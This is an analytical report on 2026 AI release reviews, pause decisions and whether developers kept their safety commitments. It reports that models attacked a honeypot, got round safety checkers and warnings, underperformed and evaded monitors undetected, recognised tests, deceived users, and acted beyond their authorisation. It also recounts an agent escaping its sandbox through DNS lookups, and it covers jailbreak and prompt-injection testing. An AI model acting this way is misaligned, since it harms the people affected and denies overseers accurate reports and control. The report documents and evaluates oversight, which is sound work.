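The main published result concerns refusals. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol requests for forbidden hacking help, written to trick them into complying, and reported that Astra refused 91.5% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. This is a large improvement, but 8.5% of the requests still worked on Astra. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker with ten tries would get through about six times in ten (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). The attacker would almost always succeed with GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attempts are not independent, and the filters would stop some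 of them, so this is only a rough guide to how much protection refusals give on their own.

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol may also make Astra look better than it is. In a similar set of tests in the system card, OpenAI used attacks designed to beat its earlier models, and noted that those models would naturally do worse. OpenAI took half of the attacks from an attacking program it had not used in Astra's training, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks.

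OpenAI concluded on 1 September that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A capability threshold describes fairly precisely what a dangerous model can do, but this standard for releasing such a model contains no number. OpenAI could have accepted a refusal rate of 85% or demanded 99%, and outsiders could not have said it had broken its own rule.

As well as using safeguards, OpenAI released Astra in stages, first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying customers and developers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers, whom OpenAI declined to name, had access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions. Fortune reported that OpenAI would let more defenders use them once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", a condition as vague as those Anthropic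 and Google had set. OpenAI admitted that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work on defence.

### Testing the model's own conduct

Filters against misuse do little to stop a model from breaking rules on its own initiative, so developers also test its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as they intend when nobody is trying to misuse it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a honeypot, a test that deliberately gives a model a chance to cheat. The model had to solve extremely hard hacking problems and could cheat by attacking part of the surrounding test system. OpenAI also tested how the models reacted to refusals and warnings, and how they handled simulated office work.

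| Share of test runs in which the model... | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| attacked the honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |
| tried to get round a safety checker that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| looked for a way round a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in office work | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI ran the first three tests without its other safeguards, to see how the models behaved on their own. The office figures are for models instructed to ask the user before certain actions. Astra also made about a quarter as many misleading statements about its coding work as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

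These are good results if the model did not realise it was being tested, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. But according to the AI newsletter Transformer, the possibility of being in a test came up much more often in Astra's reasoning than in GPT-5.6 Sol's. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of these limits. It wrote that a lack of observed failures did not establish that the model would be reliable in other settings. The honeypot test in particular had used only two planted targets, in one unusual kind of task.

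To get closer to real conditions, OpenAI had Astra redo more than 54,000 coding tasks taken from its employees' work. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI based these flags on the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. But according to the same system card, Astra's chain of thought is shorter and reveals less about what the model is doing, so some of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour that was harder to see.

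### Outside testing

The refusal rates, the honeypot results and the Critical rating come from OpenAI's own assessment. TNW (2026) pointed out that when Astra came out, nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's launch figures, and that OpenAI had compared Astra with its own previous model instead of the latest ones from Anthropic or Google.

Outsiders did some testing before the release. On 7 August OpenAI had promised to involve government agencies and AI safety organisations in testing Astra's capabilities. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks that hid malicious instructions in material the model had to read, such as web pages. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27% against GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports OpenAI's claim that Astra is harder to manipulate, although these attacks differ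 from the requests for hacking help.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, also had early access. According to Transformer, Apollo concluded that its results were much less informative because Astra was aware of being tested. Using an independent tester removes the developer's conflict of interest, but it doesn't help if the model behaves differently whenever it is tested.

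### The written case and the decision

A developer then has to explain why the model is safe enough to release. For Astra, OpenAI published a long system card and a short summary, *Safety overview* (2026). The summary includes a finding that counts against release, which is that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could underperform on a test without getting caught when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when they told it to sabotage a task.

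OpenAI argued that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise broke fewer safety rules than its predecessor. It also wrote that it would not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond some limit unless it had new ways to show that a model was well behaved. But Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called the trend deeply worrying because the company had no good substitute for reading a model's reasoning, Transformer reported.

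The safety frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2025 each describe a procedure for deciding whether such a case is good enough.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Google DeepMind, February and September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the evidence | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, which makes a recommendation | Staff, who write reports on capabilities and safeguards and seek internal and outside comments | Staff, who write a "safety case" arguing that the risk is acceptable |
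| Who decides | The chief executive or a person the chief executive chooses | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A suitable "corporate governance body", such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council |
| Who else can object | The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the decision before the company goes ahead | The framework gives nobody outside the company's own councils a veto |

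These procedures may have changed since. Anthropic has reorganised its policy around periodic risk reports, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its framework.

At all three companies, the people who made the final decision worked for the company that would profit from the release. OpenAI's safety group could only advise, so the chief executive could release a model against its recommendation. Anthropic required two people to make the decision, but one of them was the chief executive. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board, had to be told but could not block a release. Google DeepMind's procedure is the hardest to assess from outside because it did not name anyone as responsible.

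OpenAI has the clearest formal veto. In October 2025, when it reorganised as a company with more conventional shareholders, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its Safety and Security Committee could stop a release even if the model was within the framework's limits. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, led the committee at the time. Its members sit on the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI, so the check is internal, but the managers who want to launch the product do not run it.

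It is hard to tell how much the committee matters in practice. OpenAI did not name the person or group that approved Astra in either its 1 September announcement or its safety overview. Readers can learn a good deal about the evidence from those documents, but not whether anyone with the power to object did.

### Why OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day (Ray 2026: *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It also went beyond what users had asked for without checking back with them.

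Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. The two faults make each other worse, because a user who gets a false report may never learn of an unauthorised action that they could otherwise have undone.

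Jain also said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is one of the main things customers want from an AI agent, because they don't want to supervise every step. So the training that makes a model more useful may also make it more likely to ignore an obstacle put there on purpose.

News organisations disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press described a delay (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), while AFP's headline called it a cancellation (*OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), it also said that it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6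 while it worked on the faults. OpenAI had therefore cancelled this version, and customers would have to wait for a later one.

Stopping the release hurt OpenAI. Its annual developer conference was the next day, and Jackson noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. This makes it more plausible that the company took the test results seriously. The decision also shows that a developer's own review can stop a product shortly before launch.

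Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout was right. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, welcomed the decision but said that OpenAI had not publicly defined what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said in the same piece that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

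Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed might not fix the underlying problem, and asked for evidence that any improvement held beyond those tests. Whether improvement extends beyond the tests is the main question about GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

### What the Astra review missed

On the day OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published troubling results about GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for almost a month. In simulations, Astra attacked software projects without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. According to Jackson, it invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source software.

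OpenAI's honeypot test had found no attacks. The institute gave the model different tasks, so the two results do not contradict each other, but they show that a perfect score on one test does little to predict the result of another. Astra often seemed to know it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the behaviour concerning, because the model was not certain it was in a simulation and also attacked targets it had described as real.

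The finding also affects how to read the GPT-6.1 decision. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 did worse on two evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which had serious faults of its own. Comparing each model with the last one can catch a decline, as it did here, but it can't show that the earlier model was safe enough to be the standard.

The review also did not establish whether GPT-6 Astra would ever underperform on purpose without being told to. The tests showed only that it could do so undetected when instructed. But OpenAI recorded some cases in which Astra tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew about the monitoring, which GPT-5.6 Sol had not done.

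Hidden underperformance by a model would do the most harm in safety work. OpenAI wrote in August that it expected models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. If a model covertly did that work badly, the safeguards for the next model could be weaker than the developer believed.

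## Review periods that developers set for themselves

The developer decides how long a release review lasts. Sometimes it announces in advance how long it will wait, or what has to happen before it continues. Outsiders can then compare the company's actions with its announcement, and its own safety staff can cite the announcement when a manager wants to launch early.

The value of announcing a review period depends on its terms: what starts the period, what the developer must show at the end, what happens if nobody makes a decision, who may lengthen or shorten the period, and what the public can read. In 2026 Anthropic promised one report by a fixed date, further reports at regular intervals, and a delay of at least six weeks before it trained its next model. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in September without naming an end date.

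### A report by a fixed date

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April, giving selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, it promised a public report within 90 days, by 6 July. *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, which is hostile to Anthropic, advised companies to put off any purchase or plan that relied on Mythos's abilities until that date.

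A fixed reporting date helps people who distrust the company. They know when to look for the report, and they need no technical knowledge to see whether it has appeared.

It is harder to say what the report should contain. According to flyingpenguin, a list of confirmed flaws with steps for reproducing them would support Anthropic's claims, while repeating totals that the model itself had graded would not. Either would count as a public report. The blog's view was largely fixed by June, when it compared Mythos to a 1908 airship that a promoter sold to investors and that ripped apart soon after its first launch. But it was right that Anthropic could meet the deadline without settling the dispute over its claims.

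The choice of 90 days also limited what Anthropic could disclose. The software industry usually allows 90 days to repair a flaw before disclosing it, so a flaw that a partner found on 7 May could stay secret until 5 August. A report on 6 July could describe flaws found on the first day of the programme and flaws already patched, but could give only totals for most of the others.

Anthropic did not delay any decision about access until the report was published. It added about 150 organisations to the programme on 2 June and released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 27 days before the report was due. flyingpenguin complained that Anthropic had expanded the programme, and had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, before producing the evidence it had promised. This broke no promise, but a report that comes after a decision can't inform it. OpenAI had at least published its six-month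 report on GPT-2 together with the next version of the model.

### A delay with a check at the end

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the six-week delay on 30 November in an essay that also proposed new laws on AI. Journalists disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a pause in the release of the company's latest model. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, described a delay in training.

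Ortutay's version matches what Amodei wrote. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced Amodei's paragraph on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, "from November to January". Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic would release the model well after pretraining began, because it would first have to finish that phase, train the model further and test it.

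The confusion probably arose because Amodei also described two other holds, neither with a stated length, and Johnson quoted those descriptions. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, noted that all current Claude models remained on sale despite the delay and that Amodei had neither named the next model nor given a launch date. Smaller-scale research also continued, and Amodei wrote in a footnote that it would make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

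Outsiders can't work out when the six weeks end because Amodei gave months but not dates. A delay of exactly six weeks would end in January only if Anthropic had planned to start on 20 November or later. A delay from 1 November to 1 January would last almost nine weeks. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, so outsiders can't count from a public event either.

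The aims were to better protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Both are good reasons to wait before pretraining, since nobody can take back stolen weights. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time, but he did not say in that paragraph how high the standard was or how the company would measure it.

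Anthropic will decide for itself whether to extend its delay. Amodei wrote that it could do so "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". According to Johnson, outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, but Amodei's statement gives them no say in the decision. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that a government should be able to block training or a release, but only through "a well-defined administrative process", to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions. He described no comparable process for Anthropic's own decision in January.

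The best evidence that Anthropic means to use the time is its transfer of staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Most came from the teams that build and run its models. A company that only wanted good publicity would be unlikely to take so many people off that work. Still, the transfers show only effort, and Anthropic could still fall short of the standard it wants.

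Some readers suspected that the delay did not slow Anthropic's work. One LessWrong commenter asked whether the company had finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Neither had evidence about Anthropic's schedule, and outsiders cannot tell a real delay from an ordinary gap between training runs.

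### Reports at regular intervals

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a recurring review period. Under version 3, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic pledged to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report assesses the danger from the company's models together and is not tied to any single launch. Anthropic also pledged to publish a safety roadmap, a plan of improvements in areas such as security and alignment. It described the roadmap's goals as public targets against which it would grade itself, not as binding commitments. Later versions of the policy may have changed these terms.

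A repeating schedule has an advantage over a single deadline like the one for Glasswing, because readers can compare successive reports to see whether the company has dropped a worry or quietly changed its method. Writing the reports also prompts staff to look regularly at risks that no single launch raises, such as what several models could do when they work together inside the company.

However, Anthropic can release several models within the longer of these intervals. It launched Fable 5 on 9 June, version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 on 9 November. With six months between risk reports, all three launches could have fallen between one report and the next. Readers would then have had to work out from the individual system cards how the overall risk had changed.

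The schedule also specifies only when Anthropic must assess the risk. It does not by itself require Anthropic to hold back a model if the results are bad.

### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent escaped from its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from the internet. Its task involved looking up information. It used its search tool, then tried and failed to reach a search engine directly. Finally it exploited the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to turn a website's name into a numerical address. A sandbox that blocks ordinary web traffic may still let these lookups through, and OpenAI had not filtered them well enough. The agent used them to reach a public chatbot outside the company.

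These details come from *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. According to the article, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI rated the incident as less serious than earlier ones.

On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused the training and evaluation of its latest models, as well as any internal use in which they could operate tools. ChatGPT and the customer API kept running. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI had also delayed part of its training in August, after an episode that *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described as a model's escape from its sandbox.

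OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The public learned of the pause five days after it began, but OpenAI did not announce its end until 23 October, 22 days after training resumed. During those 22 days, anyone relying on OpenAI's last announcement would have believed that its most advanced training was still on hold.

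OpenAI cited tighter security controls and a ban on internet access during frontier model training as its grounds for resuming, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the same two measures. OpenAI had also blocked the DNS route at two independent layers, so that one faulty filter could no longer let an agent out. It decided to begin a new training run, with more training against this kind of behaviour, rather than restart the affected one.

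These measures fit the problem, but OpenAI had been confident before. The agent escaped 23 days after the company restarted its largest run under August's stricter isolation rules. A ban on internet access works only if the engineers find every route out, and in September they had missed one. OpenAI also could not rely on training alone to keep an agent inside, because its reward system already penalised such escapes.

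OpenAI noticed the September escape within minutes, whereas it had taken a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The extra monitoring it introduced in August may explain the difference. The faster detection is a reason to give OpenAI's judgement in October more weight than its judgement in August. But "confident" has no agreed meaning, and OpenAI alone decided when the word applied. It also warned that it might have to pause again.

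### Dates without conditions, and conditions without dates

| | Glasswing report | Delay of pretraining | Risk reports | September training pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | The launch on 7 April | A planned start on an unstated day in November | The previous report | The escape on 20 September |
| What the developer must show | A public report | Progress that satisfies Anthropic | An assessment of its models' overall risk | Safeguards that make OpenAI confident |
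| If nobody decides anything | Partners keep their access | Training can begin in January | Current models stay in use | Training stays paused |
| Who can change the length | Anthropic | Anthropic, which has said it may extend the delay | Anthropic, by revising its policy | OpenAI |
| What the public gets | The report | Amodei's essay | The reports | An announcement of the pause, and one of its end 22 days late |

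A review period defined only by its length ends whether or not the work is done. Anthropic adopted a period of this kind in November, as an experiment. It will not use a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work on making later models more capable, during the model's first 14 days. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, and that a qualified agency be able to lengthen it considerably.

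Anyone with access to Anthropic's records could easily check whether it had followed the 14-day rule. But the wait ends even if testers have found nothing useful, or have found a problem that hasn't been fixed. Fourteen days is also short compared with the time some faults take to surface. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had to build and run its own simulations, published its troubling results on GPT-6 Astra 25 days after OpenAI released the model.

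A condition without a date has the opposite faults. The developer is supposed to wait until the problem is solved, however long that takes, but it can decide on any day that it has waited long enough, and outsiders have no set date on which to ask whether the condition has been met. OpenAI's pause could have lasted any length of time without breaking its terms. A vague condition makes this worse, because nobody can show that the developer resumed too early.

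Who has to make the case also depends on the wording. OpenAI was to stay paused until it became confident, so the burden of proof lay with the people who wanted to resume. Amodei wrote that Anthropic could extend its delay if it was *not* satisfied, which puts the burden on people who want more time. If the evidence in January is unclear, Anthropic's wording favours starting the training run, while OpenAI's would have favoured waiting. However, Amodei also wrote that Anthropic required a higher standard before training the next generation, and a cautious reader inside the company could treat that as the rule. Amodei's two statements are compatible only if somebody checks the standard before the run begins.

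A developer can combine a date with a condition. Anthropic partly did this by naming a month before which it would not start training and two things it wanted to improve. Anthropic would have been easier to hold to its word if it had also published a standard, promised to explain the January decision, and said that training would not start until a named person approved it.

Some researchers doubt that anyone can write a good enough standard yet. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks the science of risk assessment is still too immature to avoid disputed judgement calls about blocking a model. He therefore prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may spend on AI research, which takes far less judgement to enforce. Amodei is open to such limits but prefers to block the training or deployment of more capable models until safety catches up, because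 this gives companies a reason to make their models safer. A cap slows careful and careless companies equally. I doubt either man would be persuaded by the other's argument alone, because their disagreement depends on whether anyone can reliably tell that a model is safe.

### What a delay costs

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the best score rises by about 1.6 points during a six-week delay (14 × 42 ÷ 365), 1.2 points in 30 days, the length of the federal review window, and 3.5 points in 90 days.

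Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes about 19 weeks. A company with that lead could apparently wait six weeks and still be more than 12 weeks ahead.

But recent models have beaten the trend. The best score rose five points in the 67 days between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on 9 November, a rate of about 27 points a year.

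| Length of delay | Cost at 14 points a year | Cost at 27 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.5 points | 1.0 points |
| 30 days | 1.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Six weeks | 1.6 points | 3.1 points |
| 90 days | 3.5 points | 6.7 points |

The faster rate is based on a single jump between two models, and measuring from such a jump overstates the pace because scores rise in steps. Even so, a company planning a delay in late 2026 could reasonably fear that waiting would set it back twice as far as the older trend implies.

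The calculation is a poor guide to how long a lead lasts. On 17 November, eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. OpenAI had already been developing the model, so it didn't have to do 19 weeks of work in those eight days. The gap in published scores did not show how close that model was. For the same reason, a developer considering a delay can't tell from the index how much of its lead it would lose.

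The index also does not measure danger or lost sales. A model might gain two points by getting better at mathematics without becoming more useful to a hacker. The trend follows the best model from any company, so other developers' releases can keep raising the top score while one developer waits.

Amodei considers six weeks very substantial. He wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Losing the full six weeks would cut a 6-to-12-month lead by between 12% and 23%. Investors did not seem alarmed. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost.

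The AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect from the delay. Lifland reported that in its model, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thought slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. If the model is right, the company makes up more than 90% of the delay, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's "far from all". But the two claims may be about different things. Anthropic's next model could come out weeks late while other research, at the company and its competitors, produces dangerous capabilities almost as soon as it would have without the delay.

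In the same model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect than the one-time six-week delay if it applies to every new AI model while AI increasingly speeds up its own development. It would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed for legislation would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stressed that the estimates are very uncertain, and the longer figures assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

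## Whether developers keep their release commitments

OpenAI promised in February 2019 to discuss its decision on GPT-2 again in six months, and it published its report that August. Anyone could see whether OpenAI kept that promise. Later commitments are often harder to check, because much of what developers promise happens inside the company and because they can rewrite a policy before a promise falls due.

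### Public evidence of conduct

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities with outside help, to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether they kept these promises.

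In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 indicators, each worth one point. They gave a company the point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

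The companies earned 53% of the points on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented adversarial testing in every risk area listed in the commitments.

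A company could score low without breaking its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required the companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep some practices private. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the company scores it reports cannot average more than 17%.) Publishing details of a company's defences could help a thief, so silence is weak evidence that the defences are missing. But for each of the three indicators on weights, at least one company published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have said more.

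High scores can also be misleading. The companies did best on labelling AI-made audio and images, averaging 92%, partly because those without models that generate audio or images mostly got full marks. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

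### Promises too vague to break

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the non-profit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks published by then. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider".

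Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. OpenAI's scored 33% and Google DeepMind's 20%, and the median was 18%. The researchers deliberately set a standard that no AI developer yet met, so it is more useful to compare the frameworks with what competitors already do. A developer that copied the best existing provision for each criterion would score 54%. The Emirati company G42 came third, but that ranking needs caution because SaferAI had helped to write its framework.

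These scores measure only the text of a policy. A careful company with a short policy would score badly, and a company could score well with a policy it ignores.

The study found that every framework scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Most used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development. A developer that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise by discussing one in a meeting, so outsiders could rarely prove that it had broken its word.

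### What became of promises with a date or a condition

Records exist of whether developers kept some of their more specific promises. Anthropic's public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) also lists some promises the company kept and some it missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the company's second risk report. The table combines these sources with the study of frameworks and with cases from earlier sections. "History" marks promises that were due before 2026.

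| Promise | When it fell due | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| History: OpenAI would discuss its GPT-2 decision again | August 2019 | Kept: it published a report that month | OpenAI |
| History: Anthropic would test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months | 2024 | Late: it finished one round three days after the deadline | Anthropic |
| History: developers at the Seoul summit would publish safety frameworks | The Paris summit, February 2025 | Missed by some: six signatories had still published none when the researchers checked | Stelling and colleagues |
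| History: xAI would share the results of its safety tests | Launch of Grok 4, July 2025 | Missed: it launched the model without a model card | Stelling and colleagues |
| Anthropic would write a report on the risk of sabotage by any frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5 | The next such model | Kept: it published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic would discuss the risks of a significantly more capable model when it deployed it publicly | 7 April 2026, for Mythos Preview | Kept, if the announcement is the right date: a system card came with it | Anthropic |
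| Anthropic would not release a Mythos-class model generally until it had much stronger safeguards | No date | Impossible to judge: it released Fable 5 on 9 June with new filters, but had set no standard for them | Anthropic |
| Anthropic would report publicly on Project Glasswing within 90 days | 6 July 2026 | Kept at least in part: it published an update on 22 May | Anthropic |
| Anthropic would publish a risk report every three to six months | August 2026 | Kept: the second report appeared on 14 August | The Next Web |
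| OpenAI would resume training once it was confident in its safeguards | No date | Impossible to judge: it resumed on 1 October and said so on 23 October | Radar Digital |

The lapses vary in seriousness. Anthropic itself disclosed that it had finished its tests three days late, and said the extra time had improved them. It then lengthened the testing interval to six months. The missing card for Grok 4 was more serious. xAI's draft framework had set specific capability thresholds, and according to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. The final framework, published in August 2025, left those thresholds out.

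For Glasswing, Anthropic had promised to report what it had learned, along with "the vulnerabilities fixed and improvements made that can be disclosed". It published an update on 22 May, day 45 of the 90. Anthropic described what it had learned about the backlog of repairs, and reported that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws it had told them about. It gave much less detail about the partners' repairs. For instance, Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, but Anthropic did not say how many Cloudflare had fixed. Anthropic promised "much more detail" once users had installed the patches.

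Anthropic can fairly claim that this update met the deadline, because it had promised only what it could disclose. But the project's main page, as it stood in November, had entries for April and October and none for July. As Garrity noted, Anthropic opened its public ledger of flaws on 22 May and did not update it until early September, so the ledger was more than six weeks old by the 6 July deadline. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, adds that the ledger does not show what partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly repair in their own software.

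In April, Anthropic also promised, without setting a date, to work with security organisations on practical recommendations. In its May update, it gave advice, mainly to patch faster and get basic protections right, but acknowledged that the advice was not new.

The risk reports were published closer to their deadline. If the six-month period began on 24 February, when the policy requiring the reports took effect, the second report came ten days before the deadline. On the same schedule, Anthropic has until mid-February 2027 to publish the next one.

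One promise in the table has a disputed starting point. The policy in force in April required Anthropic to discuss a much more capable model's risks when it "publicly" deployed the model. gentic.news relayed an allegation that Anthropic was late with Mythos Preview, because outsiders had access weeks before the announcement. Anthropic did write on 7 April that many partners had been using the model for several weeks. The allegation is weak, since a trial with selected companies is not public deployment in the ordinary sense. But such promises have a gap, because a duty to publish that begins with public deployment does not cover the first tier of a staged release, even when the people in that tier are running the model on important systems.

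### Promises changed before they fell due

A developer that changes a promise before it falls due has not broken it. People who relied on the old wording may still be worse off, especially if nobody tells them about the change.

To find out how often this happens, Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks for *Silent Revision* (2026), along with whatever each developer had published to explain its revisions. Seven developers had at least two versions. Zhu followed 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions and counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what triggers a commitment, who must act, how firm the duty is, or what follows from a test result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn that the specific commitment had changed, and in which direction.

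Developers had published explanations for eight of the pairs, and those eight pairs contained 392 material changes. The explanations did not mention 118 of the changes (30%). For another 134, they mentioned the commitment or its general type but not what had changed, for example by reporting that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive. A reader therefore could not have identified 252 of the changes (64%) from the explanations. The other four pairs were xAI's, and xAI had published no explanation for any of them.

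Across all 12 pairs, 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. When the 173 new commitments are also counted, these changes made up just under half of all material changes. Developers were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Readers could not have identified 70% of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them.

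Google DeepMind had set a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, giving twice the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress as an example. The next version of its policy compared progress only with "historical rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access. The next version of its policy made this access discretionary, and OpenAI did not include this among the 12 changes it listed.

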